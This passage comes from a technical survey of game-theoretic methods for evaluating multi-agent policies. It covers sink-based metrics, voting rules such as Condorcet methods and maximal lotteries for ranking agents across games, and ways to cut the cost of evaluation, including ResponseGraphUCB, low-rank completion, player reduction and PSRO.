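Whether agents would stay in the cycle depends on how they learn. The agents in this model respond only to each other's latest policy. In another standard model, agents respond to the average of everything the others have done so far. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that such agents can keep cycling through four joint policies only if some mixture over those four is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. The only candidate here is for both agents to toss a coin, which gives each a payoff of 0.5. This is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 0.75 by switching to the safe policy, so agents that respond to the average would eventually leave the cycle.

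### Searching for the best sink

Agents that take turns switching to best responses always end up in a sink, but which one depends on where they start and which agent happens to move at each turn. Yan and colleagues add random exploration to steer the agents toward the sink with the highest score. Their training system stores the last m joint policies and the payoffs from each.

In each round, the system computes the average performance x of the recent joint policies in memory and sets an exploration rate of ε^κ, where ε is between 0 and 1 and κ increases with x, so agents explore less when those policies perform better. The system then picks one agent at random to train a best response while the others keep their policies. Each agent, including the one picked, has a probability of ε^κ of exploring instead, which means choosing a policy at random. If any agent explores, the system simulates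 the new joint policy to measure its payoffs.

The system normally stores the new joint policy in memory, replacing the oldest entry, only if that policy strictly raised the chosen agent's payoff. If the current joint policy is a pure Nash equilibrium, the system stores the current policy again instead. With a probability equal to the exploration rate, it stores the new joint policy regardless.

Without exploration, the memory eventually fills with joint policies from a single sink and stays there. Exploration lets the system escape from any sink, but it escapes from sinks with high payoffs much less often. The theorem is that as ε shrinks to zero, so does the probability that the memory contains any joint policy from outside the best sink.

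For this to work, κ has to rise steeply with x. With two agents and two sinks, leaving the better sink might take one exploratory choice, while leaving the worse one might take three, one by each agent and one by the memory. For the better sink to still be harder to leave, κ must be more than three times as large there. With n agents and v sinks, the theorem requires κ to grow by a factor of more than vn − n + 1 whenever x rises by δ. This δ must be smaller than the gap between the best sink's score and the next best.

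The memory also has to be long enough to measure that gap. Any path inside a sink can be broken down into complete cycles and a leftover piece no longer than the longest cycle, L. If payoffs are at most J_max, the leftover shifts the average by at most L · J_max / m. Writing δ₀ for the gap between the scores, the theorem requires

m ≥ 2 · L · J_max / (δ₀ − δ)

With a longest cycle of 4, a maximum payoff of 1, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the memory must hold 8 / 0.05 = 160 joint policies.

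### How practical is the guarantee?

Yan and colleagues suggest the function κ = (vn − n + 2)^(x/δ). With two agents, three sinks, δ = 0.05 and an average performance of 0.5, κ is 6^10, or about 60 million, so the exploration rate is ε to the power of 60 million. In a worse sink with an average of 0.4, κ is still 6^8, or about 1.7 million. If ε is 0.5, agents there would explore about once in 10^505,000 rounds. In practice, they would stay in the first sink they reached.

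A larger δ reduces κ but requires a longer memory. With δ = 0.09, κ at the better sink falls to about 21,000 and the required memory rises to 800. An engineer could also keep δ at 0.05 and set ε extremely close to 1. With ε at about 0.9999999, agents would explore roughly once in 1,000 rounds when the average was 0.5, and in more than 80% of rounds when it was 0.4. That might be a usable search procedure, but the theorem only covers the limit as ε goes to zero. It doesn't establish how small ε has to be or how long the search will take.

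The theorem also assumes information that an evaluator rarely has before searching: the number of sinks, the length of the longest cycle and the gap between the best two scores. Upper limits on the first two are enough, but they can be too large to be practical. The only obvious limit on a cycle's length is the total number of joint policies. For the ten different warehouse robots, using that limit would require a memory with 390 million entries, 40 times the number of joint policies. The memory-based metric avoids this problem because the evaluator chooses m. If the gap is unknown, the evaluator can pick a tolerance, and a second theorem guarantees a sink whose score is within that tolerance of the best.

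Every training run must also find an exact best response, which is a harder condition to meet. Reinforcement learning usually finds only an approximate one, and a small error can change which policies the agents switch to. If the safe policy in the earlier example gave a reward of 0.99, an agent whose training fell 0.01 short of the best response's reward might choose the safe policy and leave the cycle.

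Yan and colleagues report no experiments and leave practical applications to future work. They contribute a definition and a set of proofs, but there is no evidence yet that the method finds good policies in a realistic number of rounds.

An evaluator who already has the full payoff table doesn't need the search. A computer can find all the sinks quickly, as with α-Rank's response graph, and standard algorithms can then find the cycle with the lowest average.

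To test whether one joint policy of the ten warehouse robots is a pure Nash equilibrium, an evaluator needs to measure only that joint policy and the 40 others that differ from it in one robot's policy. At 738 one-minute runs each, this takes about three weeks, compared with 13,700 years for the full table. The test doesn't show whether a better sink exists.

### Choosing a policy before seeing the opponent's

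A score for joint policies does little to help someone who controls only one agent. In many robotics and AI competitions, each entrant submits a program without knowing what the opponent will submit. *Evaluation and Learning in Two-Player Symmetric Games via Best and Better Responses* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to this situation by using graphs with one node for each policy instead of one for each joint policy.

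In the first graph, an arrow leads from policy A to policy B if B is a best response to A. Under the *best-dominating metric*, the preferred policies are those in a sink of this graph. In the second graph, an arrow leads from A to B unless A does strictly better than B against every opponent. Under the *non-dominated metric*, the preferred policies are those in this graph's only sink. Each metric requires only that preferred policies score higher than the rest, so it divides the policies into two groups without ranking them within a group.

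The preferred group can be large. Under both metrics, it contains only defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but both stag and hare in the stag hunt. Among the four Go players considered earlier, the adversary is the best response to KataGo, the amateur is a best response to the adversary, the professional is a best response to the amateur, and KataGo is the best response to the professional. All four are therefore preferred, even the amateur. The non-dominated metric can exclude even fewer policies, since its preferred group always includes every policy in the best-dominating metric's group.

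The 2022 paper also gives two versions of self-play for finding preferred policies. In the first, one player at a time switches to a best response if that strictly raises its payoff. Yan and colleagues prove that this version can find exactly the policies preferred under the best-dominating metric. Their proof assumes that no policy is a best response to itself and no two policies are best responses to each other, which excludes every game with a pure Nash equilibrium, such as the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

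In the second version, a player may switch to any policy that does at least as well as its current one. This is easier to carry out because nobody has to show that a policy is the best possible. In any two-player symmetric game, this version ends up only with policies preferred under the non-dominated metric, although it may miss some of them.

They tested both versions on an invented payoff table with nine policies, running each version 10,000 times for 300 rounds and recording the policies that appeared in the last ten joint policies of each run. The first version found six policies, and the second found the same six plus one more. These are exactly the sets that the two metrics select. The test confirms the proofs on one example, but it involved no training because the computer could look up best responses in the table. The metrics may also narrow the choice very little, since here they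 excluded only three and two of the nine policies, respectively.

### Do sinks predict what learning agents do?

The case for scoring sinks is strongest if learning agents end up in them. Most research on whether they do uses graphs with arrows for all better responses and studies the replicator dynamic. Sinks don't always match the regions where that dynamic ends up, and *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) shows how populations can drift out of a sink.

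Part of their three-player counterexample works as follows. Each player can stay with an old policy or switch to a new one, and everyone scores 1 if an odd number of players have switched and 0 otherwise. If nobody has switched, any one player gains by doing so. After that, nobody wants to move, so no sequence of arrows leads to all three having switched. But suppose three large populations all start near the old policy and change at the same rate. If w is the share of each that has switched, it grows at the rate

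w · (1 − w) · (2w − 1)²

This is never negative, so the populations move together toward an even split. They stop there, but the slightest push past it makes them continue until everyone has switched. In the full counterexample, the starting and end points belong to different sinks, so the populations can drift from one sink into the other. Biggar and Papadimitriou call a starting point like this a *local source*.

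One way to rule out such drift is to look at what the agents would gain from switching at the same time. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, take a joint policy s inside a set and a joint policy t outside it, and add up what each agent would gain by switching alone to its part of t:

Σ_i [J_i(t_i, s_−i) − J_i(s)]

If this sum is negative for every such pair, the replicator dynamic and similar learning rules are drawn to the set. When nobody has switched in the three-player example, each player would gain 1 by switching alone, so the sum is 3 and the set fails the test. The test takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Learning may still be drawn to a set that fails it.

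Abbadi and colleagues also show that an evaluator who knows only the arrows, which record which switches are profitable, can wrongly predict where learning ends up. In one of their games, three players have two policies each, and seven of the eight joint policies form the only sink. No player gains by switching from any of the seven to the eighth, yet some mixtures of policies that start close to the sink drift away from it. In another example, four games have identical arrows and differ in a single payoff, but learning ends up in different places.

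Abbadi and colleagues prove that if a region is stable under a broad family of learning rules, no agent can gain by switching from a joint policy inside it to one outside. A sink based on strict best responses may not meet this condition, because the best-response graph omits profitable switches that aren't best responses. In the cycle with the safe policy, for example, an agent getting 0 could leave the cycle and get 0.75. Before relying on the score of such a sink, an evaluator should check for profitable switches out of it.

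A cycle that is a sink of the better-response graph is also a sink of the best-response graph, because each joint policy in it has only one profitable switch, which must be a best response. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable for agents who respond to the others' average past play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic.

Even if agents switch only to their best response, the cycle-based metric may not give the average payoff that learners receive, because it counts every joint policy in the cycle equally. In Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors, agents who respond to average past play cycle through six joint policies, staying longer at each one with every lap, so their average payoff so far always depends heavily on the most recent joint policies.

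Cycles may matter less in games with many agents and few policies each. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result about games that have randomly chosen payoffs and at least one pure Nash equilibrium. As the number of agents grows, it becomes almost certain that every joint policy can reach such an equilibrium through a sequence of profitable switches. If there are also no ties, each sink of the better-response graph is a single joint policy, and scoring the sinks only requires comparing the payoffs at different equilibria. However, real payoffs are not random, and the result does not cover games without a pure Nash equilibrium.

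## Can policies be ranked without comparing payoff numbers?

Most of the measures so far, including the scores of sinks, depend on the units of the payoffs. This is a particular problem when an evaluator tests policies on several games, because a point in one game has no fixed value in another. Suppose three policies have the following average scores in two equally important games. The last three columns show the sum of each policy's scores, calculated in different ways.

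| Policy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Raw scores | Each game rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Each score divided by the game's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 900 | 3 | 903 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| C | 800 | 4 | 804 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Each method puts a different policy first, and the scores don't show which method is right. With rescaling from 0 to 1, adding a policy that has no chance of winning can also change the winner. If we add a policy D that scores 0 in Game 1 and 1 in Game 2, the range of Game 1 becomes much wider, and C beats B by 1.8 to 1.6.

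Raw scores can be even less comparable in practice. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares programs that play Atari video games. All of them score below −10,000 at skiing, far outside the range of scores in the other games. Nash averaging, in which an adversary picks the games, would put all its weight on skiing unless the evaluator rescaled the scores first.

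### Games as voters

*Voting-as-Evaluation* uses social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Each game counts as a voter that ranks the policies by their scores in that game, and a voting rule combines these rankings. Scores from different games therefore don't need a common unit. When policies play one another, each match can count as a voter that ranks only its participants. An evaluator who cares more about one game can give it extra votes.

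Suppose two games rank three policies in the order A, B, C, and three other games rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B in three of the five games. This makes C the *Condorcet winner*, a policy that beats each of the others in a majority of votes. A voting rule is *Condorcet consistent* if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

The Borda count is not Condorcet consistent. Here it gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, so A wins with 7 points to C's 6. Elo also puts A first, because A wins seven of its ten pairwise comparisons and C wins six. Both results depend on B, which finishes directly behind A in every game, as a slightly weaker snapshot from the same training run might. Without B, C beats A under either method. Election theorists call A and B clones because no other policy ever comes between them. Under a *clone-consistent* rule, adding or removing a clone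 can't change whether the winner is one of the clones.

### When the votes form a cycle

Voting doesn't get rid of cycles. Suppose that out of eleven games, five rank the policies A, B, C; four rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B in seven games, B beats C in nine, and C beats A in six. There is no Condorcet winner, so the result depends on the voting rule. Lanctot and colleagues compared nine rules, which treat the two examples as follows.

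| Rule | How it chooses | Five games | Eleven games | Condorcet consistent | Clone consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | C | A | No | No |
| Approval | Most places in the top two | A | B | No | No |
| Borda | Most points for position | A | B | No | No |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly drops the policy with fewest first places | C | A | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Most pairwise majorities | C | Three-way tie | Yes | No |
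| Kemeny-Young | Ranking that disagrees with the votes on the fewest pairs | C | A | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that complete a cycle | C | A | Yes | Yes |
| Schulze | Compares the strongest chains of majorities | C | A | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | Equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are vote margins | C | A 64%, C 27%, B 9% | Yes | Yes |

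Lanctot and colleagues don't credit the single transferable vote with clone consistency, but it has this property when it elects a single winner.

In the cycle, Kemeny-Young, ranked pairs and Schulze all override the narrowest majority, C's 6–5 win over A. Borda picks B, which comes last least often, while maximal lotteries give B the lowest probability. An evaluator who chooses a rule before seeing the results is also choosing how any cycle will be resolved.

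Another desirable property is *population consistency*, which means that if a rule selects the same winner from two separate sets of games, it also selects that winner from the combined set. Plurality and Borda have this property, but no deterministic rule has both population consistency and Condorcet consistency. Maximal lotteries have both because they return probabilities, which is one reason Lanctot and colleagues prefer them.

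### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more policies, no rule can turn every possible set of votes into a single ranking and also meet three conditions. First, if every game ranks A above B, the final ranking must do so too. Second, the final order of A and B must depend only on how the games order those two. Third, no single game may determine the final ranking regardless of the others. Borda breaks the second condition in the five-game example, where the order of A and C depends on whether B is included.

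If the pairwise majorities contain no cycles or ties, ranking the policies by them meets all three conditions. Arrow's theorem is therefore a problem only because cycles can occur. The theorem also covers only rules that ignore the size of payoffs. Adding up payoffs meets the conditions if the payoffs share a unit, but rescaling them to a common unit can break the second condition, as happened when policy D changed the order of B and C.

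### Voting on Atari programs and language models

Lanctot and colleagues applied the nine rules to published scores of eight learning programs on 54 Atari games. Rainbow was the Condorcet winner, and all nine rules ranked it first. Only A3C changed position relative to the others. It came second under plurality, which rewards its many first places, but fourth or fifth under most other rules. The eight programs finished in a different order in every game, so the agreement on Rainbow wasn't due to repetitive games.

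Nash averaging on the rescaled scores produced a four-way tie for first place, based on only four of the 54 games. When the researchers added human scores and a program that plays at random, Nash averaging produced a different four-way tie. It was again based on four games, only one of which was among the first four. After the same additions, the voting rules kept the original eight programs in almost the same order. But the voting rules are less suitable if some games are near-copies of others, because every copy gets a vote, whereas Nash averaging is designed so that such copies don't affect the result.

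On a benchmark of 25 language models and eight tasks, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner. Nash averaging put 87% of its weight on the one task GPT-4 did not win, and ranked GPT-4 tied for first with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lanctot and colleagues also ranked all the models by applying maximal lotteries repeatedly, removing the winners each time. The overall benchmark scores of text-davinci-002 and text-bison-001 differed by only 0.07, but text-davinci-002 performed better on a majority of tasks and ranked a full level higher.

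### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Kemeny-Young becomes impractical with many policies, because even 16 policies have about 21 trillion possible rankings. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it by giving each policy a rating θ and adjusting the ratings to minimize

L = Σ N(a, b) / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ))

Here N(a, b) is the number of votes that rank a above b, the sum covers all ordered pairs, and τ sets the scale of the ratings. A vote for a over b adds almost nothing to the loss if θ_a is far above θ_b, and almost 1 if θ_a is far below, so when the ratings are well separated, the loss is close to the number of disagreements that Kemeny-Young counts. In the five-game example, the order C, A, B has four disagreements and A, C, B has five. Because the loss changes smoothly, a computer can reduce it in small steps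 without checking every ranking.

Elo uses the same differences between ratings but a different loss. If p is the probability of the actual result under the ratings, Elo's loss is −ln p, while the soft Condorcet loss is 1 − p. When a policy wins despite a p of only 0.01, Elo changes the ratings in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.99, and the soft Condorcet method in proportion to p(1 − p), or 0.0099. Big upsets therefore have a large effect on Elo ratings but hardly any on soft Condorcet ratings. This is how C can come first in the five-game example despite having fewer pairwise wins than A.

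Lanctot and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss gives a Condorcet winner the highest permitted rating, but lowering the loss in small steps may not reach the minimum. They tested the method on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources, grouped by the number of alternatives. Where a Condorcet winner existed, the method put it first 92% to 100% of the time in groups with up to 500 alternatives, but only 56% of the time in the group with more than 500.

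The method is most useful when many pairs have not played each other. In simulated tournaments among 20 players of known skill, it recovered the true order better than the other methods tested when at least 59% of pairs had not played each other.

A harder test used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, played by 52,958 people. A payoff table covering every possible line-up would need about 10^33 entries. Lanctot and colleagues instead fitted rankings to about 28,000 of the games and predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000. Elo put an average of 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order, compared with 8.10 for the soft Condorcet method and 10.5 for guessing. The improvement over Elo is about one pair in every four games, and may be slightly overstated because 8.10 is the lowest error on those 3,000 games at any point in training.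 A variant with a different loss reached 8.05, but it doesn't guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first, and it picks A in the five-game example.

### Equilibria without payoffs

The usual definition of an equilibrium also needs payoff numbers, because a best response to an opponent who randomizes is the policy with the highest average payoff. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a vote. Each player only has to rank its own options for each combination of choices the others might make. Each ranking counts as a ballot, weighted by the probability of that combination, and the best response is whatever the voting rule selects. The definition of an equilibrium is otherwise unchanged.

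Suppose an opponent throws rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Then 25% of the ballots rank paper first, rock second and scissors third; 30% rank scissors, paper, rock; and 45% rank rock, scissors, paper. Borda gives rock 1.15 points, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.8, so rock is the best response. Average payoffs give the same answer.

Majority voting and comparing average payoffs can give different rankings in the stag hunt. A majority vote favors hunting stag whenever the partner is more than 50% likely to do so. Average payoff favors it only when that probability is above two thirds, because a failed stag hunt loses more points, relative to hunting hare, than a successful one gains. If the partner hunts stag 60% of the time, a hunter who follows the vote averages 2.8 points, compared with 3 for hunting hare.

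Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if gradually shifting the ballots' weights can change the voting rule's winner only by passing through a tie. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. But Borda can turn a game between direct opponents into one that isn't zero-sum, so the fast methods for zero-sum games no longer apply.

They used this approach to reanalyze the published Atari scores, with one player choosing a program and an adversary choosing the game. Their voting rule gave each program one of four grades in each game, depending on which quarter of that game's scores it fell in. Rainbow came out strongest again, so its lead doesn't depend on giving every game equal weight, as the earlier voting in effect did. But the grades are coarse, and two programs in the same quarter count as equal even if their scores differ considerably.

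### Ranking within games, then across them

An evaluator can also use payoffs within each game, where they share a unit, and votes across games, where they don't. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* to evaluate search algorithms that a language model had written and repeatedly revised. They ran the process five times and compared each resulting algorithm with 15 established ones on 446 games. Within each game, they ran α-Rank on the payoff table and ordered the algorithms by the share of time α-Rank gave each one. They then treated each game's order as a ballot and combined the ballots with Soft Condorcet Optimization.

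On 19 games not used in development, the new algorithms had an average rating of 509.4, against 503.2 for PUCT, a standard search method. In the loss formula, a six-point gap corresponds to finishing higher more than 99% of the time. The new algorithms ranked above PUCT in only 62% of these games, so the ratings shouldn't be read as predictions.

The new algorithms' overall first place doesn't depend on using Soft Condorcet Optimization in particular. With 50 milliseconds per move, they outranked each of the 15 other algorithms, on average, in a majority of games in all four groups tested, and an algorithm with a majority over every rival comes first under any Condorcet-consistent rule. The lower places are less certain. On the 19 unseen games, RPO had the second-highest rating, although score-bounded search did better against the new algorithms, which outranked it in 52% of games and RPO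 in 56%.

This check takes the ballots from α-Rank as given, but a different method of ranking the algorithms within each game could change them. Some of the ballots are also noisy. In the two-player games, which make up most of the collection, each pairing had at least 100 matches. But a four-player game has 3,876 combinations of the 16 algorithms, so about 17,100 matches per game averages fewer than five per combination. Li and colleagues used an infinite α, so a chance result that reverses an arrow has its full effect on the ranking.

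The ranking depended on the computing budget. One of the new algorithms came first on the unseen games with 50 milliseconds per move, but seventh out of 16 with 1,000 simulations per move.

### The cost of ignoring size

Suppose policy A scores 1 point more than policy B in 99 games and 1,000 points less in one. If each game counts as one vote, A wins 99 to 1, even though B scores about 9 points more per game on average. The same can happen when a drone policy is usually slightly faster than its rival but occasionally destroys the drone. Similarly, GPT-5 mini usually beat Gemini 3 Pro at poker but finished last in chips.

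Gemp and colleagues prove a limit on how much payoff a player can lose by following a vote. The limit is most useful when roughly the same amount is at stake whatever the other players do. If one rare situation has far more at stake than the rest, the limit allows a loss nearly as large as the amount at stake in that situation.

The two-stage method preserves some information about the size of payoffs, because it averages them within each game before ranking the algorithms. A rare disaster lowers an algorithm's average in that game and may drop it several places. But no disaster, however severe, can drop the algorithm below last place on that game's ballot.

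If some failures are unacceptable, an evaluator can set a maximum failure rate, exclude the policies that exceed it, and rank the rest by counting each game's ranking as a vote. The evaluator must judge which failures are unacceptable, but doesn't need a common unit for all payoffs. Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. An evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time.

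## Can evaluation avoid playing every combination?

Running every joint policy of the ten different warehouse robots 738 times would take 13,700 years. An evaluator can save time by repeating some combinations fewer times or skipping some entirely, but either way has to make assumptions about the missing results.

### Stopping once an arrow is clear

With an infinite α, an error in a payoff affects α-Rank only if it reverses an arrow in the response graph, but one reversed arrow can change the whole ranking. In the earlier example with four Go players, α-Rank gives KataGo a 40% share of the time because the adversary can displace it. If the adversary's true win rate against KataGo were 52%, there would be about a 31% chance that it won fewer than half of 100 sampled games. KataGo would then seem to beat everyone, and α-Rank would give it 100%.

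Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many runs are enough to prevent this. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and every switch of policy changes the switching agent's payoff by at least Δ. All the arrows are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ if each joint policy gets more than

n = 2 · ln(2 · |S| · K / δ) / Δ²

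runs, where |S| is the number of joint policies and K the number of agents. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, because an arrow can't flip if both payoffs are within Δ/2 of their true values. For the warehouse, with δ = 0.05, a smallest gap of 0.1 requires 4,418 runs per joint policy, and a smallest gap of 0.01 requires about 442,000.

Their guarantee for a finite α is too conservative to be useful. For two agents with two policies each, α = 1 and populations of 50, it requires roughly 10^56 runs per joint policy to estimate every share of time to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. In their simulations, about a thousand runs per joint policy gave reasonably accurate rankings, even in larger games.

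Evaluators rarely know Δ in advance, and equal numbers of runs waste effort on arrows that are already obvious. Rowland and colleagues therefore propose *ResponseGraphUCB*, which decides what to run as results come in:

1. List every pair of joint policies that differ in one agent's policy. Each pair is an arrow of unknown direction.
2. Pick a joint policy from a pair still on the list and run it once.
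3. Update its average payoffs and the confidence intervals around them.
4. Remove a pair from the list when the switching agent's two intervals no longer overlap.
5. When the list is empty, run α-Rank on the estimated payoffs.

Distinguishing two payoffs that differ by 0.5 takes only about a hundredth as many runs as distinguishing two that differ by 0.05. Knowing the game's structure also reduces the number of runs. In a symmetric win-or-lose game with two policies, the algorithm took 244 runs at 90% confidence without using the symmetry, and 20 when it could use it, because a policy wins half its games against its own copy and only one matchup was left to test.

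Larger games were harder to evaluate. A table of ten football agents has 900 pairs to resolve, and the strict versions of the algorithm used up their limit of 100,000 simulated matches. Requiring more confidence could even leave more arrows wrong, because one version then used nearly all its matches on a few close pairs. In randomly generated games, a version that accepts slightly overlapping intervals needed about a tenth as many runs and still got most arrows right, but it has no guarantee of accuracy.

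An evaluator who runs out of time can still report a range for each policy's score. Rowland and colleagues find this range by setting the unresolved arrows to give the policy its highest possible score, then its lowest. If only the arrow between KataGo and the adversary is unresolved, KataGo's score lies between 40% and 100%. The number of possible graphs doubles with each unresolved arrow, but Rowland and colleagues prove that a standard shortest-path calculation finds both extremes without checking every graph.

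The algorithm never finishes if two payoffs it has to compare are exactly equal. It reduces the number of repeat runs, but it still has to run every joint policy at least once, which would take nearly 19 years in the warehouse.

Correcting for luck also reduces the number of repeated runs needed. Wellman and colleagues describe a simulated market for computer parts in which each run took seven hours of processor time and profits depended heavily on customer demand. Researchers estimated how demand affected profits and adjusted each result to account for it, which cut the amount of simulation needed by up to half.

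### Playing the matches that matter

Some arrows don't affect the ranking. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) gives an example with two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents always beat the bad ones, and one good agent beats the other 55% of the time. α-Rank puts all its weight on the better of the two good agents, so the only difficulty is finding out which one is better. ResponseGraphUCB also uses many matches to compare the bad agents, which are exactly equal.

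The method starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff tables. It draws tables from this distribution and runs α-Rank on each to estimate how uncertain the ranking is. For each match it could play next, it simulates possible results, updates the distribution for each one and measures how much uncertainty about the ranking would remain. It then plays the match expected to reduce that uncertainty most.

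In a game with four agents, this method concentrated matches on the two good ones but was only slightly more accurate than ResponseGraphUCB. It had a clear advantage in a game with five bad agents and three good ones that beat one another in a cycle. But choosing a single match in the four-agent game took 80,000 α-Rank calculations. That much computation could be worthwhile for a game like Dota 2, which can take two hours to play, but the tests covered only small invented games.

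An evaluator who needs only one approximate equilibrium can skip far more combinations. Wellman and colleagues describe a search method that records, for each joint policy tried, the largest gain found so far from a single agent switching policies. At each step, it takes the joint policy with the smallest such gain and tests another switch from it. This usually finds and confirms an approximate equilibrium after trying a small fraction of the combinations.

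With two players, evaluation is guaranteed to find an approximate equilibrium without playing every combination. Suppose each player has 1,000 policies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Start with any policy s for the first player, and test all 1,000 of the second player's policies against it to find the best response, b. Then test the first player's other 999 policies against b to find the best response to b, called r. If the first player chooses between s and r with equal probability and the second plays b, each plays a best response to the other half the time, so neither can gain more than 0.5 on average by switching. This requires playing only 1,999 of the million combinations, but 0.5 is half the full range of payoffs, and guaranteeing an exact equilibrium requires playing them all.

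### Filling in missing payoffs

If similar policies get similar results, the evaluator can estimate some payoffs without playing those matches. Suppose each row policy and each column policy is given r numbers, and each payoff is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The *rank* of a payoff table is the smallest r that can reproduce the whole table this way. For example, a table in which every payoff is the difference between the two policies' strengths has rank 2 (or 0 if all the strengths are equal).

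In *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) measure a random selection of entries, fit a low-rank table to them, and run α-Rank on the result. They prove that for n policies and a table of rank r, a number of entries proportional to n · r · log n is enough, compared with n² in the full table. In experiments on tables from real games, they cut the number of entries by 60% to 80%.

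Many real tables don't have low rank. AlphaStar's table of 888 StarCraft policies has rank 888, the highest possible, and the tic-tac-toe table also has full rank. Du and colleagues still approximated the AlphaStar table with rank 32, because most of its variation follows a few patterns. But an approximate table can be accurate on average and still have the wrong favorite in close matchups, which reverses arrows. Rowland and colleagues tried filling in the football table and generally got the fewest ranking errors by fitting the log-odds of winning, as multidimensional Elo does.

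Filling in the missing payoffs is hopeless if each payoff is unrelated to the rest, as *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions* (2019) notes about tables of buyers' valuations. Even low rank isn't sufficient. A table of zeros with a single entry of −100 has rank 1, but if the sample misses that entry, the completed table will contain only zeros. The proof by Du and colleagues therefore requires more entries when the important information is concentrated in a few rows or columns. It also covers only two-player tables, so it doesn't apply to a team of ten robots.

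### Replacing many players with a few

When agents are identical, the evaluator can approximate a large group with a smaller one. If 100 interchangeable robots each use one of five policies, there are about 4.6 million possible combinations. *Hierarchical reduction* could replace the robots with four players that each control 25 of them, which leaves 70 combinations.

The drawback is that robots in the reduced game switch policies 25 at a time. Suppose clearing spilled goods lowers a robot's own payoff by 1 but raises every robot's payoff, including its own, by 0.05. In the full game, a single robot that starts clearing loses 0.95, so in equilibrium nobody clears. In the reduced game, 25 robots start together and each gains 25 × 0.05 − 1 = 0.25, so in equilibrium everyone clears.

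*Deviation-preserving reduction* avoids this mistake by letting one robot switch alone. In a reduced game with four players, the evaluator measures the payoff of one robot while the other 99 act in three blocks of 33. This requires testing 175 combinations. At 738 one-minute runs each, they take three months, compared with about 6,500 years for all 4.6 million. Everyone using the same policy is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game.

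The reduction still misses the effect of one or two unusual robots on the rest. Suppose each robot is careless with probability 2%, and a single careless robot obstructs the only exit. There is an 86% chance that at least one of the other 99 is careless. In the reduced game, only three blocks could be careless, so the chance is 6%.

Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that player reduction can be arbitrarily inaccurate in the worst case, but report that the deviation-preserving kind has worked reasonably well in a range of natural games. One study used four or six players to represent financial markets with up to 216 traders. It found that the approximation added little to the gain available from switching strategies, compared with the normal variation in results. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023) is more cautious about the general practice, saying that dozens or hundreds of players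 are replaced with fewer "in the hope that" the analysis will approximately hold.

A *mean-field approximation* goes further by treating the group as infinitely large. Each agent responds only to the shares of the population following each policy, and no agent can change those shares alone. In a prisoner's dilemma with random pairing, a cooperator in an infinite population of half cooperators and half defectors averages a payoff of 1.5. In a population of ten with five cooperators, only four of a cooperator's nine possible partners cooperate, so it averages 1.33. This error shrinks as the population grows, provided each agent's influence also shrinks. But one robot blocking the exit can stop a hundred others as easily as ten, and the mean-field model leaves out that effect.

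### Growing the table one best response at a time

An evaluator can start with one or two policies and add others as they become relevant, instead of choosing them all in advance. The *double oracle* method finds an equilibrium of a small table, then searches the whole game for each player's best response to it. It adds those responses to the table and repeats until there is nothing new to add. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that the equilibrium of the small table is then also an equilibrium of the full game.

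An example from Wellman and colleagues shows how the order in which policies are added matters. Two players have the same four policies. Policies 1, 2 and 3 always earn 1, 2 and 3 points respectively. Policy 4 earns 4 against policy 1 or itself, 6 against policy 2, and 8 against policy 3. If the evaluator adds the policies in numerical order, the most a player can gain by leaving the current equilibrium rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then drops to 0 when policy 4 is added. Double oracle starting from policy 1 adds policy 4 immediately and stops. Its table has four entries instead of 16, although the search for a best response still has to consider every policy.

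*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended this to games too large for an exact search, under the name *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) divides each round into three phases. The program measures the missing payoffs, uses a *meta-solver* to choose how often each existing policy should appear in a mixture, and trains new policies against that mixture by reinforcement learning.

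The meta-solver determines which opponents the new policies face. If it returns a Nash equilibrium, PSRO is double oracle with approximate best responses. Weighting all policies equally gives a version of fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of past play. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives ordinary self-play. In the biased rock-paper-scissors game, training against α-Rank's equal mix of rock, paper and scissors rewards throwing rock, while the Nash mixture can't be exploited.

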